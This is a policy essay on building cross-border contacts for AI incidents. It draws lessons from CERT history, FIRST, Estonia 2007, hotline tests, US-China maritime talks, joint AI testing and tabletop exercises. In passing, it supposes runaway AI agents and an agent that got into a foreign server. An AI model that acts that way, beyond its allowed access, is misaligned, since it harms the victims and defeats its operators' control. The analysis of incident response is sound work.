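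Governments need to be able to reach each other when the victim of an incident doesn't know which company to call. Hugging Face was in this position for four days in July. If the target had been a hospital network in Wuhan, Beijing would have spent those four days guessing who was attacking it, while Washington might have been able to find out by asking a few American developers to search their records. Beijing could hardly have asked the developers itself. An American company may also be unwilling to report a flaw directly to a Chinese ministry, or may fear that its own government would object. The company would then have to warn Washington, and Washington would have to warn Beijing, so both steps need a working contact.

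Only governments can restrain a government that is preparing to retaliate. Australia never came close to retaliating over the Medicare breach. It is an ally of the United States, the data were not sensitive, and Albanese's response was to complain to Altman. So the incidents of 2026 are a fair test of how quickly people find a cause and start repairs, but they provide little evidence about whether contacts prevent retaliation.

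### Incidents missing from the table

These are incidents that companies found and chose to disclose, or that a victim made public, and many others are missing. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and puts the likely total above 80. His company sells help with such incidents, so he has a reason to estimate high. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI alone admitted to more than 80 incidents when investigators asked, but published only 27. If that is right, the public has seen about a third of the incidents OpenAI knew of, and cannot tell whether it told the victims of the others sooner or later than it told Australia.

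The table probably omits the slowest cases, since undetected incidents have no discovery date. But it may also exaggerate how slow companies will be in future. Several of these discoveries came from a first search through months of old records, after companies had learned from the Hugging Face attack what to look for. A developer that monitors its models live should detect incidents sooner, as OpenAI says it did in New South Wales.

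The sample also makes developers look better informed than they would be in a deliberate attack. All six incidents happened while a company was testing or training its own models, so it had the logs. A criminal group running a downloaded model on rented computers would leave no records with the developer and would not report the incident. The first to know would then be the victim or a CERT that recognised the same traces in two places, and a direct contact at OpenAI would be of little use to either.

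## How working contacts between experts have performed in past crises

When criminals run a downloaded model on rented computers, a victim or a computer emergency response team (CERT) will have to figure out what is happening. CERTs have done that kind of work together since the late 1980s, and they are the closest existing example of what supporters of trusted contacts want for AI. Nuclear safety, health and finance also offer comparisons, but treaties and official bodies played a larger part in those fields.

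### How response teams came to trust each other

On 2 November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself, spread through thousands of computers and brought the early internet to a halt. Computer scientists across the United States spent two days stopping it, mostly by emailing and phoning each other. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke 2020), a history that draws on interviews with seventeen early leaders of the field, describes how the scientists wondered whether a program they received was a repair or a virus, and whether a caller was really from MIT. Participants later wrote that "the 'old boy' network worked".

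The American defence agency that paid for the network did not want to depend on those friendships again, so it set up CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, as a single point of contact reachable at any hour. The agency announced it on 6 December, and the first call came that night. Most of the staff had not helped to stop the worm, and some had no experience of computer security. One of them, Mark Zajicek, answered the phone, took down the details and passed them to somebody who understood them. Callers did not know Zajicek, so they had to trust the institution. The first CERT was therefore closer to a formal alert line than to a circle of acquaintances. Japan and South Korea later modelled their own teams on it.

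In 1989 another worm, called WANK, infected computers around the world. Scientists at different sites analysed it separately and made small errors, so they did not realise they all had the same worm. Responders later said they could have acted sooner with a way to share information among people they trusted. Eleven teams, nine of them from US government agencies, formed a joint system in 1990. Two years later it became FIRST, the network that Audrey Tang now wants to extend to AI.

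FIRST's members could not know every newcomer personally, so they wrote admission rules. An existing member had to nominate the candidate, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve. The candidate also had to explain whom it served, how to contact it and how it could communicate securely. Two teams that had never met could then work together because somebody else had already checked both.

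Personal acquaintance still influenced who got into FIRST. Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC met Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found a German team, at a technical meeting in Amsterdam in July 1993, and soon vouched for his team's membership. Ken van Wyk, who organised the first of FIRST's smaller members-only meetings, remembers people slowly coming to trust each other over dinner. But people mostly went to meetings near home, and FIRST held no annual conference in the eastern hemisphere until 1999. In September 1996, 42 of its 59 members were American. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998, South American ones from 2002 and African ones from 2010. Slayton and Clarke conclude that parts of the system became global while others stayed regional, because the friendships and institutions behind them were regional. If AI evaluators recruited through friends, their network could take just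 as long to include African members.

The Americans also had a practical reason to help foreign teams, because hackers abroad were attacking American networks. After two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers, CERT/CC and the Danish police helped the local computing centre catch them. The Danish research network then formed its own team in the summer of 1991. In 1992 hackers attacked American and European government sites from computers at three Australian universities. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities risked losing a good deal of research money if the attacks continued. They stopped the attacks, then asked their government to fund a response team. When it refused, they started one anyway.

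### Estonia's two-person team

In spring 2007, after the Estonian government removed a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn, attackers disrupted websites and online services across the country. Estonia's national CERT had two members, Hillar Aarelaid and Tarmo Randel, according to *CERT-EE* (2026), a history by RIA, the state agency that runs the team.

Aarelaid's team traced the traffic and found that it came mostly from hijacked computers in the United States, over which Estonia had no power. Aarelaid knew which addresses to block, and two outsiders, Bill Woodcock and Kurtis Lindqvist, could get network operators to take the request seriously. The two emailed operators around the world, asking them to block each address at its source. By dawn they had deflected the attackers, according to a 2007 account quoted by Infosec Institute. Woodcock also photographed Aarelaid so that he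 could vouch for him to an international group of network security specialists.

Nextgov's *Lessons from Estonia* (2011) credits informal relationships like these and adds that Estonia had no formal mechanisms for quick and effective coordination. That makes the case unusually good evidence for the value of personal trust, because no official alert line could have produced the result. But the request was also easy to grant, since blocking an attacking address takes an operator little effort, inconveniences few customers and does not need a minister's approval. A company asked to shut down a model that thousands of businesses use would have far more to lose, and might want more than the word of a respected engineer.

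Experts who rely on trust tend to keep other people out. In *Secrecy versus Openness*, Schmidt (2014), who interviewed Aarelaid, Woodcock and Lindqvist among others, also describes communities of technical experts as pivotal after large attacks. He finds that they work much like the volunteers who write open-source software, but are substantially less open. Secrecy helps them hide their methods from attackers, but also makes it harder for a parliament or an excluded country to find out what they did.

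Estonia later added formal arrangements. In 2015 the agency extended staffing from office hours to around the clock. Two years later members of the team set up a secure chat channel for the CERTs of EU member states, which first used it during the WannaCry ransomware attack. WannaCry did not spread in Estonia, but that is little evidence that the channel helped. The team's head at the time partly credited earlier work on protecting hospitals and other health institutions.

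Britain's experts also exchanged information quickly during WannaCry, but it did not reach every hospital in time. More than 34% of National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, found files encrypted, according to Chatham House. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. Even in ordinary times, crucial alerts often never arrived because of gaps in forwarding, according to *Tell Them They Are a Responsible Entity, Not a Customer*, an interview study of response teams that each serve one sector. An evaluator in Tokyo could warn a friend in Jakarta about a faulty medical model within minutes, but the warning might still not reach the clinics that use it.

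### What keeps teams from sharing

For *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, Dominioni and Hinkel (2025) asked staff of twelve national CERTs (more generally called CSIRTs) and three international bodies how they work together. The twelve countries included Russia, Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands. They found that teams within a country usually first contact each other through personal relationships, which often exist alongside formal agreements. Lack of trust hinders sharing everywhere, but especially between countries.

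They trace this reluctance partly to politics. A government may not want its CERT to help a state whose foreign policy conflicts with its own, or it may treat technical information as a matter of national security. Staff who knew their foreign counterparts also leave or change jobs. A CERT may also act out of self-interest, sharing information only in exchange for something or answering a request for help only once the incident has started to spread to its own networks. If AI evaluators behaved the same way, the first country to suffer an incident would get the least help, although its early warning would be the most useful to others.

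Dominioni and Hinkel do not report how many teams described each problem, and teams that agree to an interview about cooperation are probably more cooperative than average. But their findings come from people who do this work, on at least four continents, and make it hard to believe that technical staff trust each other simply because they are technical.

Several of the obstacles would remain even between teams on friendly terms. Two CERTs may lack a common language, so Dominioni and Hinkel suggest that each CERT have a multilingual focal point for foreign requests. Teams may also classify incidents differently, have to obey conflicting privacy laws, or have no contact with their own foreign ministries. Some countries have no national team to call. As of August 2025, 96% of European countries had one, compared with 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania.

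CERTs reduce the need for deep trust by labelling the information they share. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender marks each piece of information with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may share it. *The Use of Public Data and Free Tools* (2023), a review of research on national CERTs, treats the protocol as necessary when teams exchange incident reports, details of software flaws or signs of an intrusion. Recipients can still leak, but the sender only has to trust them to follow a simple rule, and doesn't have to predict what they would consider sensible to share. AI evaluators could adopt the protocol's labels immediately.

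### When politics reaches the membership list

Tang's proposal assumes that technical trust does not require political alignment. *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity* (Tanczer, Brass and Carr, 2018) partly supports this, concluding from interviews with representatives of response teams that such teams can sometimes get past geopolitical tensions in ways that political actors cannot. The interviewees had an obvious interest in that conclusion, so it helps to look at what has happened to particular members.

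China and Taiwan are the most encouraging case. Both have teams that take part in APCERT, the Asia-Pacific network, even though Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and tries to keep it out of international bodies. The programme for APCERT's November conference in Sydney scheduled Denise Tsai of Taiwan's team to speak about hacking groups and cloud services, followed directly by Ming Liu of China's team with a survey of language models for code security (APCERT, 2025). Taiwan's team had also joined the network's July drill on ransomware and generative AI (TWCERT/CC, 2025).

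The conference programme doesn't record who attended. Conference talks are also much less sensitive than a live incident, and a Taiwanese analyst who found Chinese government hackers in a ministry's network would be very unlikely to tell the Chinese team first. But the conference lets the two teams meet without either government conceding anything about Taiwan's status. That might be enough for analysts in Taipei and Beijing to compare traces in an incident that neither government had caused, such as a runaway agent from an American company.

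FIRST could not stay out of a political dispute in 2019. In May, the US government put the Chinese company Huawei on a list that barred it from doing business with American firms. FIRST, which by then had 492 teams in 92 countries, took legal advice and suspended Huawei in September. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2019), it was unclear whether information shared by members could count as a restricted technology export.

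FierceTelecom reported that Huawei lost access to FIRST's specialist discussion groups and to an automated platform for sharing malware data. The suspension could also have made it harder for Huawei to repair flaws in its own systems, which would have harmed its customers in many countries. FIRST said it regretted the decision, and its director, Chris Gibson, argued that everyone should try to limit the effect of sanctions on incident responders. So the network's leaders still wanted to work with Huawei but thought the law no longer let them.

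In 2022 FIRST, a private association of response teams, suspended the membership of the industrial systems team at Kaspersky, a Russian company. Kaspersky (2022) announced the suspension on 28 March, about a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It did not give FIRST's reasons, but the timing makes the war a likely cause. The company protested that the decision cast doubt on "the fundamental principle of trust". A year earlier, a UN group of government experts had said that governments should avoid politicising response teams. That advice was addressed to governments and was of little use to a private association under legal or public pressure.

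Politics also affected financial experts. In February 2023 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, suspended Russia over the war in Ukraine. According to *Financial crime watchdog FATF suspends Russia's membership over war in Ukraine* (Hummel and Melander, 2023), the task force had never suspended a member before.

These cases are few, but they suggest that technical contact survives a long-standing dispute better than it survives a new sanction or a war. People in a long dispute have had time to find arrangements that both governments tolerate. A new sanction can suddenly make routine emails illegal, and nobody on the list may know which ones. Some individuals may have kept talking after the suspensions, though an American engineer who kept sending malware samples to Huawei would have taken a legal risk. Russian experts also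 remained in some discussions. Russia's national CERT, for example, answered Dominioni and Hinkel's questions in 2025.

Governments could remove some of this risk beforehand. The US government could state, for example, that warning a foreign team about an AI incident does not count as exporting technology, whatever sanctions are in force. The exemption would have to list what a warning may contain, because a full account of how a model failed could reveal a lot about how it was built.

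### Nuclear accidents, finance and health

Chatham House used desk research and interviews to compare past crises. The comparison is mainly about which crises lead to lasting reform, so it provides more evidence about institutions than about friendships between experts.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. Chatham House credits this partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which provided a place to negotiate, and partly to a danger to human life that nobody could ignore. The rival blocs accepted legal duties without first having to trust each other, because each could see that an accident in one country threatened people in others. This gives some support to the case for binding duties, although governments agreed to these only after a catastrophe.

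During the financial crisis of 2007–08, as asset values fell by more than $2 trillion, central banks and finance ministries coordinated emergency lending, guarantees and bailouts without waiting for new treaties. Because these officials could commit public money, or get emergency powers to do so, two central bankers could reach a decision during a call. Two AI evaluators would usually have to write to their superiors first.

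Acquaintance presumably made some of those calls easier, but Chatham House does not separate its effect from those of shared harm and existing institutions.

COVID-19 shows what can happen when governments receive an official warning and then act separately. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020, convened an emergency committee, and published regular reports and a response plan. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, China strictly controlled movement, and New Zealand had early success in trying to eliminate the virus. Estimates of excess deaths worldwide range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Chatham House finds that the WHO had no enforcement powers and was already weak when the pandemic began.

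A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* later criticised a lack of transparency and weak operational cooperation. Better contacts between health officials might have helped with both, but could not have made governments share vaccines that their voters were demanding. The recent Pandemic Agreement still leaves critical guidance non-binding or missing.

### Trust, duty or shared interest

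The table gives a judgement about what did most of the work in each case. Others could reasonably weigh some of them differently.

| Case | What people needed from each other | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Internet worm, 1988 | Analysis and repairs within two days | Personal trust |
| Hackers in Denmark and Australia, 1991–92 | Help in finding the attackers | Shared interest, since American networks were the targets and NASA paid for Australia's connection |
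| Attacks on Estonia, 2007 | Blocks on hostile traffic | Personal trust |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Simultaneous rescues of banks | Shared interest, backed by legal powers |
| After Chernobyl, from 1986 | Binding safety rules | Shared interest, which produced the legal duties |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Coordinated controls and a fair supply of vaccines | Nothing was strong enough |

Personal trust worked best when the favour was small and the person asked could grant it alone, as when a network operator quickly blocks an address. When governments had to spend billions or accept limits on themselves, shared interest mattered much more, though COVID-19 shows that national interests can override even a strong shared interest. Legal duty did not start the cooperation in any of these cases, but law gave some people the power to act, as with the central banks, and stopped others, as with FIRST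 and Huawei.

Trust and interest are also hard to separate. Fraser and her colleagues befriended foreign responders while doing work their employer wanted done, and the friendships lasted because both sides kept finding each other useful. AI evaluators can't be expected to build similar ties at receptions if they have no problem to solve together.

This suggests a fairly modest role for direct contacts in an AI crisis. The Wuhan hospital from the sample notification needs a list of accounts to disable, which one engineer could send to another if the law allowed it. Engineers would find it much harder to arrange the shutdown of a profitable model or to calm a government that suspects an attack.

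### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

CERTs mostly exchange traces of attackers, whom both the sender and the recipient want to stop. An evaluator who explains how an AI model failed may also reveal what the model can do and how to turn it against its users. Governments treat the most capable models as strategic assets, and a 2026 US export control on a frontier model affected even European allies. Lawyers in 2019 worried that ordinary malware data might count as a technology export, and they would worry far more about test results from such a model. The difference is one of degree, because unrepaired software flaws are also valuable to spies, and CERTs still share many of them.

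In 2007 the Estonians could see the attack traffic arriving, and the operators they asked for help controlled the networks it passed through. With AI, a private company usually has the logs and the means to stop the system. According to Chatham House, companies and governments have strong incentives to keep what they know to themselves.

FIRST's history suggests one way round this, which is to admit companies. By September 1996 companies made up 39% of its members, the largest group. A task force on FIRST's future expected competition and confidentiality agreements to cause problems, but Slayton and Clarke find that these concerns seem to have faded as people moved between universities, governments and firms. AI developers would be more difficult members, because a security company usually reports what an attacker did to a customer, whereas a developer would often have to report a fault in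 its own product to a group that included its competitors.

AI evaluators also have fewer shared practices to draw on than responders do now. Experts in 1989 had identical copies of a worm and still failed to recognise that they were the same. An AI model can respond differently each time someone runs it, so evaluators in two countries could give it the same instructions and honestly report different results. They would need to agree in advance on how many runs to make, which settings to record and how large a difference should worry them.

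AI safety institutes already collaborate on benchmarks and joint tests. Chatham House credits voluntary exchanges between experts with building some agreement across national differences, for example on which uses of AI should be off limits. It recommends forming the first cross-border response teams from the institutes of allied countries, which already trust each other and have intelligence-sharing agreements. Those teams could probably start soonest, but they would settle their terms and test methods without Chinese evaluators, who would then have to learn or dispute them during a crisis.

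## Keeping channels working in ordinary times

The response teams that Chatham House wants to form from allied institutes could wait years for a serious AI crisis, and by then many of their members may have left. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Governments on friendlier terms need one too, though they usually lose touch for more ordinary reasons, such as staff turnover.

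### How contacts go stale

Channels that rely on personal contacts can change when people change jobs. Oliver Guest was the lead author of a 2023 guide to unofficial dialogues on AI safety and led the international team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. By mid-2026 he had joined Britain's AI Security Institute, according to his former colleagues Elmgren and Koh. A Chinese researcher who knew him from his old job would now be writing to a government employee, who has to follow different rules on what he may say.

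A contact list can go out of date quickly. Suppose an office lists one contact at each of six partner offices, and each contact has a 30% chance of leaving within a year. If nobody updates the list, the chance that all six contacts are still in place after a year is about 12%. Listing a deputy at each partner office raises the chance of having somebody to call at all six to 57%. If the office also checks the list every three months and replaces anyone who has left, that chance is 96% just before each check. These figures assume that people leave independently of each other, but an election or a reorganisation can remove a contact and the deputy in the same week.

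Channels also fail when nobody has left their job. A ministry may replace its phone system, or a new spam filter may start blocking foreign attachments, and neither side will notice until somebody tries to call or send a file.

Funding problems develop more slowly. A finance ministry can easily mistake a line that has carried no emergencies for a waste of money, and even heavily used services can lose funding. In April 2025 the US government came within a day of letting its contract for CVE lapse before CISA extended it. Response teams around the world use CVE, a catalogue of software flaws, to be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Asia Society thinks a lack of capacity to evaluate frontier models also makes it hard to turn a dialogue into a durable process, even when leaders have endorsed it.

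Governments also cancel meetings to show displeasure. Test messages and drills can catch wrong numbers and give staff practice, but they can't do much about deliberate cancellations.

### Test messages and drills

Operators on the Moscow-Washington hotline test it every hour. The Americans traditionally send on the even hours and the Russians on the odd ones, using harmless texts such as encyclopedia entries or passages from classic fiction. The first cable ran across northern Europe, where a bulldozer cut it near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. The tests let each side notice such a break within about two hours, even when the leaders had no messages to send.

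The lists of cyber contacts get lighter checks. Since 2013, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has asked its 57 members, including Russia and the United States, to name contacts for cyber incidents. Its secretariat runs communication checks to see who replies. The United Nations opened a similar worldwide directory in May 2024, where states can list both a diplomat and a technical expert. More than 100 states had joined by 2025. The directory's rules provide for a "ping" test every six months, in which each contact is asked to confirm receipt.

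The International Atomic Energy Agency runs exercises of different sizes under the conventions that followed Chernobyl. The smallest exercises only test whether national contacts answer. The largest take place every three to five years, most recently in June 2025, when more than 75 countries spent 36 hours responding to a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power station.

| Activity | How often | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
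|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline test message | Every hour | A cut line, a broken machine or an absent operator | Whether a leader would reply |
| OSCE communication check | Periodically | Wrong addresses and contacts who don't answer | Whether the contact can get facts from other ministries |
| UN ping test | Every six months | The same | The same |
| APCERT drill | Once a year | Whether teams can analyse a staged attack and pass on what they find | Whether they would tell a rival about a real one |
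| Atomic energy agency's largest exercise | Every three to five years | Whether countries' assessments and public advice agree | Whether a government would admit a real accident promptly |

It is hard to know how much these activities help in a crisis, because crises are rare and the countries that drill most are probably the best prepared anyway. The strongest evidence is for the simplest checks. If a contact doesn't answer a test message, someone can correct the entry that week, which is useful whether or not regular contact builds trust. Regular practice doesn't guarantee that a channel will work when needed, however. Indian and Pakistani officers traditionally use their military hotline every week, but Pakistan still had trouble connecting it in May 2025.

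Drills can also cause the confusion they are meant to prevent. In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. A practice message about a runaway AI agent should therefore carry the word "exercise" in every field, in both languages.

### Twenty-eight years of talks about ships and aircraft

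The best example of routine meetings between rivals comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the United States and China signed in 1998 to make encounters between their ships and aircraft safer. Officers who run operations attend the meetings, along with officials from their headquarters. In April 2025, representatives of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard met officers of the Chinese navy and air force in Shanghai (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2025).

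The two sides discuss real events. Their meeting in Hawaii in November 2025 covered "typical cases of naval and air encounters", according to the Chinese navy statement quoted in Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. They also review each year how well both have followed a set of rules for such encounters. An AI dialogue could easily copy this format. Engineers could take one incident from the past six months, such as an agent that got into a foreign server, and compare what each side saw and when.

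Both sides also use the meetings to repeat old complaints, and neither government had to give up its position to attend. In its April 2025 announcement, the United States gave the purpose as reducing unsafe and unprofessional behaviour by Chinese forces. After the May 2026 session, the Chinese navy agreed that contact helps front-line troops avoid miscalculation, then objected to American "close-in reconnaissance", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

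China stopped the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News. The 20-month gap included the balloon incident of February 2023, when scheduled contact between officers who knew each other from these meetings might have been useful. China never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link, but Elmgren and Koh write that cancelling the related talks made the link effectively unusable.

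It is unclear whether the meetings made the sea and air safer. The 2001 collision near Hainan happened three years after the agreement. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten. The increase began before the talks were suspended in August 2022, so the suspension did not start it. The Pentagon reported fewer risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, months before the talks resumed. The leaders' decisions probably drove both the pilots' behaviour and the meetings. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023), which also covers other navies' arrangements, calls it unclear how well existing mechanisms would cope with incidents at sea.

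The suspension complicates Godek and Elmgren's conclusion, drawn partly from the MMCA, that regular, narrow and mutually useful dialogues last. The talks were regular and narrow in 2022, but China cancelled them because it gained more from cancelling than it expected to gain from the next session. The conclusion better explains how such dialogues recover. In 2024 the two militaries could return to an existing format, set of rules and list of participants, which is much easier than negotiating new ones.

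Elmgren and Koh would put an AI channel in civilian agencies, partly because they expect political shocks to disrupt military institutions more. China's response to the Pelosi visit only weakly supports that expectation. Of the eight measures China announced, three cancelled military talks and five suspended civilian cooperation, including on drugs, organised crime and climate change.

The talks have gone better recently. The session in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 was the first military contact after Trump's visit to Beijing (Dang, 2026, *US and China hold candid maritime military safety talks*). The latest session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and shortly after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two sides agreed on topics for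 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication had met for the fourth time earlier that month, in Washington.

The new AI incident channel has no such routine yet, at least in public. Nobody can send the first test message until the two governments tell each other who will staff the channel.

### Testing AI models together

AI safety institutes already work together routinely through a network founded in November 2024 and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members at the time of the renaming were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

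Institutes in Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while doing their work. An AI agent can carry out a chain of steps by itself, such as looking up an order, checking a customer's record and writing a reply. The institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks of this sort, from areas such as customer service and office work. Agents could finish a task successfully and still mishandle data, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*. An agent might, for instance, send a customer the right refund but attach somebody else's address. The institutes concluded that getting the task right is not enough to show that an agent is safe.

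To run such a test, people in two countries have to agree on what counts as a leak and who judges the unclear cases. Each side sees how careful the other is and how it reacts to an awkward result. Afterwards both have the same tasks and similar software, so if an agent in Seoul began leaking patient records one night, evaluators in Singapore could try to reproduce the fault by morning. Two offices that had never worked together would first spend days agreeing on a method.

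This is a good argument for AI Safety Asia's claim that joint testing builds enough trust for regulators to call each other, but it isn't evidence that they do. The Medicare breach suggests some caution. Australia belonged to the network and had joined in its tests, yet its AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. The missing link was in Canberra, so good links with Singapore would not have helped.

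Joint tests are also unhurried. Participants write to each other during office hours about models that nobody is using in an attack, and their lawyers have months to approve the results. They can finish a test without exchanging home numbers or learning who can authorise an urgent disclosure. An institute could fix this with little extra effort by ending each joint test with a drill, in which one side reports an invented fault on a Saturday and the other has to find someone who is allowed to discuss it.

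### What players learned in Dalian

Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis, come closer to a real one. On 24 August 2026 the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) ran one in Dalian, alongside a meeting of senior officials from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. About forty people from governments, companies, universities and think tanks took part. According to PECC, the question was whether participants would know whom to call when an AI-related disruption crossed borders.

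Two groups spent three rounds managing a disruption to regional shipping and trade. In each round, every participant separately recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause. Worry and expected damage rose sharply from the second round. Understanding stayed low until near the end of the exercise, so an alert system that required a confirmed cause would have been triggered too late.

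Each AI system had done what its operator intended, and the trouble came from the way they interacted. Suppose one port's software diverts ships to save fuel while another port's software raises fees in response to the queue. Neither operator would find a fault in its own logs or have anything to report under a rule about malfunctions, and only people who compared the two sets of logs would see the problem.

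Participants also started cooperating across borders late, and had to improvise, because they had no agreed channel. Both groups separately asked for one that would run from technical staff up to trade officials. This is fairly good evidence that such a channel is missing and that people want one once they have had to work without it. The exercise could not show that a channel would have helped, because no group had one. AI Safety Asia, which facilitated the exercise, wants governments to build such contacts, and a scenario about whom to call naturally draws attention to them.

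PECC used the results of the exercise in a written contribution to an APEC policy dialogue the next day, and its director briefed the senior officials' plenary. PECC is ready to run the exercise again. Next time, the organisers could give one of the two groups a contact list and an agreed message form at the start, then compare how soon each group worked out the cause.

Geneva hosted two exercises in 2026. The one on 7 July dealt with regional diplomacy. The one on 6 May brought together cybersecurity and technology staff from the UN system and other international organisations. They faced disrupted operations, misinformation, legal problems and pressure on their reputation at the same time, according to UNICC (2026), the UN's computing centre. Staff like these would have to keep a UN contact directory running during an attack, so they need the practice as much as diplomats do.

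Shamir and colleagues also report that participants in the exercises with senior European officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than either a broad warning or silence. Participants struggled to decide which systems to protect first, because nobody had assessed beforehand how exposed each one was. Ministries can make that assessment before a crisis, and they have to do it themselves because foreign contacts cannot.

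### What unofficial dialogues have changed

Track 2 dialogues keep people in touch when officials can't or won't meet. In *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), Guest, Aird and Heide advise organisers of such meetings between Americans and Chinese to present them as a joint search for the truth and avoid anything resembling a negotiation. They recommend keeping speakers' identities confidential, meeting somewhere fairly neutral such as Singapore or Switzerland, and helping participants understand how little influence each of them has at home. Without that understanding, a Chinese professor might feel deceived when an American lab does the opposite of what its researcher recommended at the meeting.

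They also see a trade-off between inviting new people, which creates more relationships, and inviting the same people back, which strengthens existing ones. For a crisis network, stronger relationships matter more, provided that every meeting includes someone younger.

The longest-running unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security has brought together experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits these meetings with helping to lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks went badly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Five years of unofficial dialogue may have helped bring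 about the talks, but the two sides still didn't agree on their purpose.

The Brookings group also published a report in 2026 on a shared understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. The report may have influenced Bessent's proposed protocol on non-state actors, or he may have been reacting to Anthropic's Mythos model, as others in Washington did. There is better evidence of influence from 2020, when the Pentagon learned through track 2 channels that the Chinese military feared an attack.

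R. David Edelman has taken part in a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He sees a common interest between the United States and China in avoiding an accidental war, and told Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the two countries share a "mutual anxiety" about what AI could do to their security. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe a trip to China about two weeks before the May summit to discuss loss of control over AI. They concluded that there was a basis for a structured dialogue. Elmgren designs such dialogues for a living and so has a professional interest in that conclusion.

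Chinese participants are usually closer to their government than American participants are to theirs, as Soviet scientists were at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War. Guest and his co-authors treat this as a constraint on what the Chinese participants can say. It may also be an advantage, since a professor whom the ministry listens to can carry messages that an independent professor can't.

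### A year in a small liaison office

The calendar below is an illustration. It imagines an office of three people in a medium-sized country, with six partner offices abroad.

| When | Activity | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Exchange short notes on minor incidents and near misses | 12 |
| January, April, July, October | Contact check by phone and by the backup route, once outside office hours | 4 |
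| February | Agree with lawyers what contacts may disclose without further approval | 4 |
| March | Night drill: send a practice notification and ask for an acknowledgement within 30 minutes | 6 |
| May and June | Joint test of one AI model with one partner | 60 |
| September | Staff exchange: one evaluator spends two weeks at a partner office, and a visitor comes back | 15 |
| November | Tabletop exercise with the foreign ministry, a hospital and an AI developer | 20 |
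| December | Update the handover notes and send a one-page account of the year to the finance ministry | 5 |

The monthly notes matter because they give people an ordinary reason to write. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes continuous sharing, meant for learning and prevention, from formal notification to a designated authority. The notes should be labelled as continuous sharing. If every note counted as a formal notification, lawyers would want to read each one and the notes would soon stop.

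For the November exercise, the office should ask the developer for an engineer who works on the model. Ebner and colleagues recommend involving companies more through their development teams than through policy or diplomatic staff, and an engineer is also the person the office would need in an overnight emergency.

Handover notes should record what a successor can't find in a directory, such as which counterpart answers texts but never email, who was right about the faulty update last year, and who can get a minister's attention on a Sunday.

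A year of this work takes 126 staff days, a little over half of one person's working time. It costs about $90,000, based on $600 per staff day plus $15,000 for travel. The joint test accounts for nearly half of the days, so a poorer office could run it every second year. The total excludes a night desk, which would cost several times as much.

### Leaks and leverage

Routine contact gives people more chances to reveal sensitive information. Guest, Aird and Heide worry that safety dialogues could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful models, which would speed up development and make coordination harder. Fear of this could also lead companies to stop their staff from taking part. Guest, Aird and Heide suggest prohibiting participants from sharing technical details and favoring conceptual topics.

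That advice suits a conference better than a crisis network, whose members have to practise exchanging details. The office could practise on material that has lost its value, such as a fault the developer repaired months ago, or on a model that anyone can download. Visiting staff can work on a separate computer that holds only the joint test. A friendly visitor may still learn which models worry the host most, but an office can't have useful contacts without accepting some risk of this kind.

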